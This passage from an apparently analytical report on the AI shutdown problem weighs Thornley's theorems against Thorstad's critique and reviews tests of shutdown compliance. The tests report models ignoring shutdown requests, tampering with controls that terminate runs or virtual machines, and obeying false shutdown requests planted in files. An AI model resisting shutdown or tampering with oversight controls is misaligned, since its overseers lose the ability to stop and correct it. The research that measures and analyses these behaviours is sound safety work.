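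DeepMind's researchers had stopped the resistance by explaining how to shut down. They also stopped it by telling models that a more capable system would replace them, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the models had resisted in order to survive.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, covers more situations than earlier tests. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work and records how a model responds. The model can check a digital signature to find out whether the request comes from its authorised operator. The paper tests seven models on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real conversations with developers (SWE-chat), with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording.

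Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the software repairs, 3.6% of the command-line tasks and 1.4% of the developer conversations. The rates vary considerably by model. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weights model, failed to comply in 0.9% of the software repairs but 11.7% of the command-line tasks. Grok 4.6 failed to comply in at most 0.4% of the tasks on each of these two benchmarks, although its predecessor Grok 4 was the most resistant model in the earlier study. The tests differ too much to show that Grok has improved.

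The wording of the message also affected compliance. In the developer conversations, models failed to comply with 2.7% of plain orders to stop and 0.3% of notices that the task had been cancelled. In a separate set of runs without the signature check, non-compliance on the command-line tasks ranged from 3.1% for a message about an overseer's emergency halt to 31.1% for a warning that the token budget was nearly used up. Some models treated that warning as a reason to finish quickly.

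The signature check also addresses an ambiguity in many earlier tests, since a model that ignores an unsigned request may be guarding against an impostor. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in 23.0% of the command-line tasks without the check and in 0.0% with it. When Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work, Fable 5 stopped for one of 32 and Qwen for none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which complied with nearly all genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones.

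*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In two of the tasks, the shortcut was to tamper with the controls that would terminate a training run or a virtual machine. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, which works out to about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models.

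Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. A logit agent would respond to both changes if each raised the value of taking the shortcut. Calling success critical in a prompt may not have made the models value it more, much as Zhou and Ackerman's models did not work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly.

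### Which figures fit the bounds

The table shows which of these measurements could enter the bounds derived earlier, and what each one still lacks.

| Measurement | Where it could enter | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles in under 1% of triples (Mazeika and colleagues) | The minimum share of different-length pairs with a preference | The share of pairs with a gap, and triples that involve times of shutdown |
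| Error in valuing lotteries (Mazeika and colleagues) | The First Theorem with an error in Independence | The largest error, for lotteries about the button |
| 94.4% of choices predicted (Zhou and Ackerman) | No bound directly | Where the other 5.6% of choices lie |
| Near-maximum neutrality scores (Thorstad) | The leftover preference for staying on | The agent's sensitivity to value |
| Non-compliance rates (Biyani and colleagues) | The chance of at least one failure over many opportunities | How failures cluster, and any interference before a request |

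This report's own calculation shows how much the missing quantities matter. Suppose an agent has preferences in 90% of same-length pairs and its violation rate for Transitivity is 1%. The bound then guarantees preferences in at least 44.5% of different-length pairs, minus the share of those pairs that contain a gap. A forced-choice test doesn't measure that share. The cycle rate can also miss violations, because a triple with missing preferences can violate Transitivity without forming a cycle.

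For lotteries, suppose the largest error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best), and Prevent shifts the probability of a press by 0.8. The agent is then certain to prefer Prevent if its expected utility for the unpressed lottery is at least 0.125 higher than for the pressed one. But an average error of 0.05 could come from an error of 0.5 in one lottery out of ten and none in the others. If that lottery involves the button, the required difference rises to 1.25, which is impossible on this scale.

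The logit rule can turn a neutrality score into a leftover preference. A 60–40 split means that the agent's sensitivity times the difference in value is about 0.41. If the sensitivity is 10, the agent values the longer life 0.04 more. With the same shift of 0.8, resisting shutdown must carry a penalty of more than about 0.03 for the agent to be better off allowing it. If the sensitivity is 100, a tenth of that penalty is enough. An evaluator who knows only the score cannot distinguish these cases.

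The non-compliance rates need the most careful interpretation. Four of the seven models complied with every request in the developer conversations, over 3,000 tests each. If the tests were independent, this would put the true non-compliance rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But there were only 50 conversations, and if all tests from the same conversation succeed or fail together, the upper limit rises to about 6%. The tests also record only what a model does after a request, whereas the theorems are mainly about whether it interferes before a request is made.

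### Reading the theorems as predictions

Given these results, it is a mistake to treat the theorems as forecasts of what trained systems will do. The First Theorem implies that an agent that prefers to keep running will *reliably* choose Prevent if it meets all the theorem's conditions. No one has shown that any trained system meets them all, and in the most closely related tests, behaviour varied with the model, the setting and the wording.

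Models' stated reasons for not stopping are also more varied than a preference for staying on. In the command-line tasks, 38.6% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22.0% put the task first. In the software repairs, 14.4% claimed to be nearly finished and about half gave no reason. In the developer conversations, 18.5% accepted the request but chose the action for postponing it, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. Biyani and colleagues warn that these reasons do not establish a model's real motives.

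Thorstad argues that a forecast of catastrophe requires much more than the theorems show. He asks whether it is hard to build an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. The First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. The owner cannot predict much about the dog's response to an order from knowing that it wants to eat.

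The theorem therefore implies a catastrophe only with further assumptions about what the agent believes when humans urgently ask it to stop, and about how little it cares for their wishes. Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what we want. Thorstad accepts this, but replies that not always obeying is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He also points out that a catastrophe may prevent even an agent with many goals of its own from achieving most of them, so the agent may have no reason to carry on.

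The new tests support Thorstad's view that open defiance is rare. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed the request, but these were less than 1% of all responses. The tests also support Thornley, because agents sometimes failed to comply even with a clear, verified request. None of the tests involved a catastrophe, so they can't show how an agent would behave when the stakes are that high.

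### Reading any violation as an exemption

The incoherence of real systems doesn't make the theorems irrelevant, but it does weaken a limit they place on our confidence. Thornley observes that we can be no more confident that an agent won't try to manipulate its shutdown button than we are that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. This limit is severe for an agent that might be perfectly coherent. But almost every trained system violates some condition somewhere, so for these systems the limit is close to 100% and rules out almost nothing.

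For example, suppose an evaluator is 98% sure that a system violates at least one of the theorem's conditions and 60% sure that it will leave its shutdown button alone. If the evaluator then finds a cycle in the system's preferences, they can be certain that it violates a condition. But their confidence that it will leave the button alone rises only to about 61%, if they learn from the cycle only that some condition fails. The cycle may be unrelated to shutdown, since an agent can have cyclic preferences among three kinds of kayak and still disable its shutdown button.

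A more useful ceiling would be the probability that the agent violates a condition by more than the bound allows in choices about the button, rather than the probability that it violates a condition at all. In an example worked out here, the agent prefers the unpressed lottery by 0.3 and Prevent shifts the probability of a press by 0.8. The agent must then prefer Prevent if it violates Independence by at most 0.12. If an evaluator were 90% confident that those two figures were right, the violation was within 0.12 and the other conditions held exactly, the evaluator could be at most 10% confident that the agent would leave the button alone.

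The bound relaxes only one condition at a time, so nobody can yet be confident that it applies to a trained system. An upper bound for trained systems would need a theorem that allows errors in Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and the agent's choices all at once.

Thornley instead uses the theorems to guide design. In what he calls constructive decision theory, one decides how artificial agents should behave and then works out how to create them. He suggests asking, for each condition, whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable. In his original paper, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. In his later POST proposal, he chooses Completeness as the condition to violate.

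This use of the theorems doesn't require any existing system to be coherent, but the violation must be deliberate. Wentworth's argument in *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* shows why an accidental one is unlikely to solve the problem. Suppose we want an agent to spend resources to turn a poor result into a good one while its button is unpressed, but to refuse to spend resources to move between either of these results and one with the button pressed. By the Second Theorem's reasoning, an agent with complete preferences can't lack a preference between the pressed result and each of the other two, because it prefers the good one to the poor one.

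If preferences are transitive, the desired behaviour therefore requires them to be incomplete. In particular, the agent needs gaps between outcomes where the shutdown button is pressed and outcomes where it isn't, and a model's inconsistency about policy proposals doesn't mean it has those gaps. Wentworth adds that it is easy to design a simple agent with stable gaps but hard to keep them in a capable agent that faces many kinds of choices, since it may find a way to trade across them that effectively completes its preferences.

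### The cost of a deliberate violation

A violation large enough to matter may also make the agent less useful. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and uses POST as his example. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail. But not paying makes jail more likely. Likewise, a POST agent does the best it can within whatever length of life it has, but ignores how its actions affect that length.

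Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score does not reflect this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for the same length of life. They acknowledge that usefulness ordinarily means something closer to the expected number of coins.

The size of the loss depends on how many lengths the agent chooses among. By this report's own calculation, an agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths gets, on average, at least half the coins of an agent that picks the better one, though the number of coins lost has no upper limit. With ten equally likely lengths, it could get as little as a tenth. The loss arises only when the agent can extend its life and would use the extra time well, which includes the situations where a developer most wants it to be neutral.

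Whether the tax is justified depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown in dangerous ways, which neither the theorems nor the existing tests establish. Thorstad concludes that researchers should investigate this before accepting the tax. Thornley argues that developers need a method that doesn't depend on the agent caring about human wishes, because they may not be able to verify that it does. The two positions are partly compatible, since it can be reasonable to accept a tax to guard against a risk of unknown size.

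### Will training make agents more coherent?

Approximate theorems will matter less if more capable agents become exactly coherent. A long-standing argument in AI safety holds that this will happen, because an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility will lose out to rivals or to people who exploit it. Supporters of the argument often cite "coherence theorems" for this claim.

The cited theorems don't establish it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that an agent's preferences can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when they satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and a continuity condition. It doesn't address what happens to agents whose preferences violate these conditions. The Dutch Book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do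 worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap by adding assumptions about how an agent plans, but an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it can escape the money pump for Completeness. This undermines the claim that coherence is inevitable, but it doesn't show that coherence is unlikely.

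The evidence from language models is a better guide, and it points towards more coherence. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer cycles, valued lotteries more consistently and had more decisive preferences. The last trend matters most for shutdown, because an agent that becomes more decisive about everything will have fewer gaps. If the trend continues and extends to choices about shutdown, developers will have to train gaps in deliberately and then check that further training hasn't removed them.

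These trends could also arise because better models give more consistent answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes, without having more coherent goals. The finding that preferred outcomes did not improve the models' work fits this explanation.

### Arguments that do without coherence

Other results avoid the question of coherence by counting goals. The earlier result that even agents that choose badly tend to stay on comes from Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's 2022 paper, which relies on *retargetability*. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its goals can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If there are more ways to redirect an agent towards staying on than towards shutting down, most settings of its goals lead it to stay on.

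*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) applies the idea to training. An agent has learned a reward function that fits its training, and it enters a situation where none of the states it can reach appeared in training. It can shut down or go to a state that it can return to again and again. Suppose the agent can stay in that state for a reward of 0.8 per timestep, shutdown gives a single reward of 10, and each timestep of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Staying is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 100 and shutting down 0.8, so the agent stays on.

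Training never involved either state, so both reward functions fit the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume the two functions are also equally likely. If there are nine states of this kind, shutdown can have the highest reward in at most about one in ten of the possible arrangements, so the agent is unlikely to choose it.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all reward functions that fit the training are equally likely, because trained models learn general features of situations. Someone who has taught a model not to steal one kind of pet can expect it not to steal another, and a model that has learned to honour ordinary shutdown requests is more likely to honour an unfamiliar one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues on which this work builds. Knowing what most rearrangements of an agent's values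 would lead to reveals little about how an agent with one particular set of values will behave.

Krakovna and Kramar's version also reintroduces the assumption of coherence, because its agent maximises its learned reward exactly. Turner and Tadepalli's version doesn't, but to make a forecast from it, an evaluator must estimate a probability distribution over the goals training might produce, instead of measuring ε. The low rates of non-compliance in current tests suggest that training does not pick goals at random, at least in situations that resemble the training examples. Nobody has measured how different a shutdown request can be from those in training before a model stops complying, so it is unclear how far this pattern extends.
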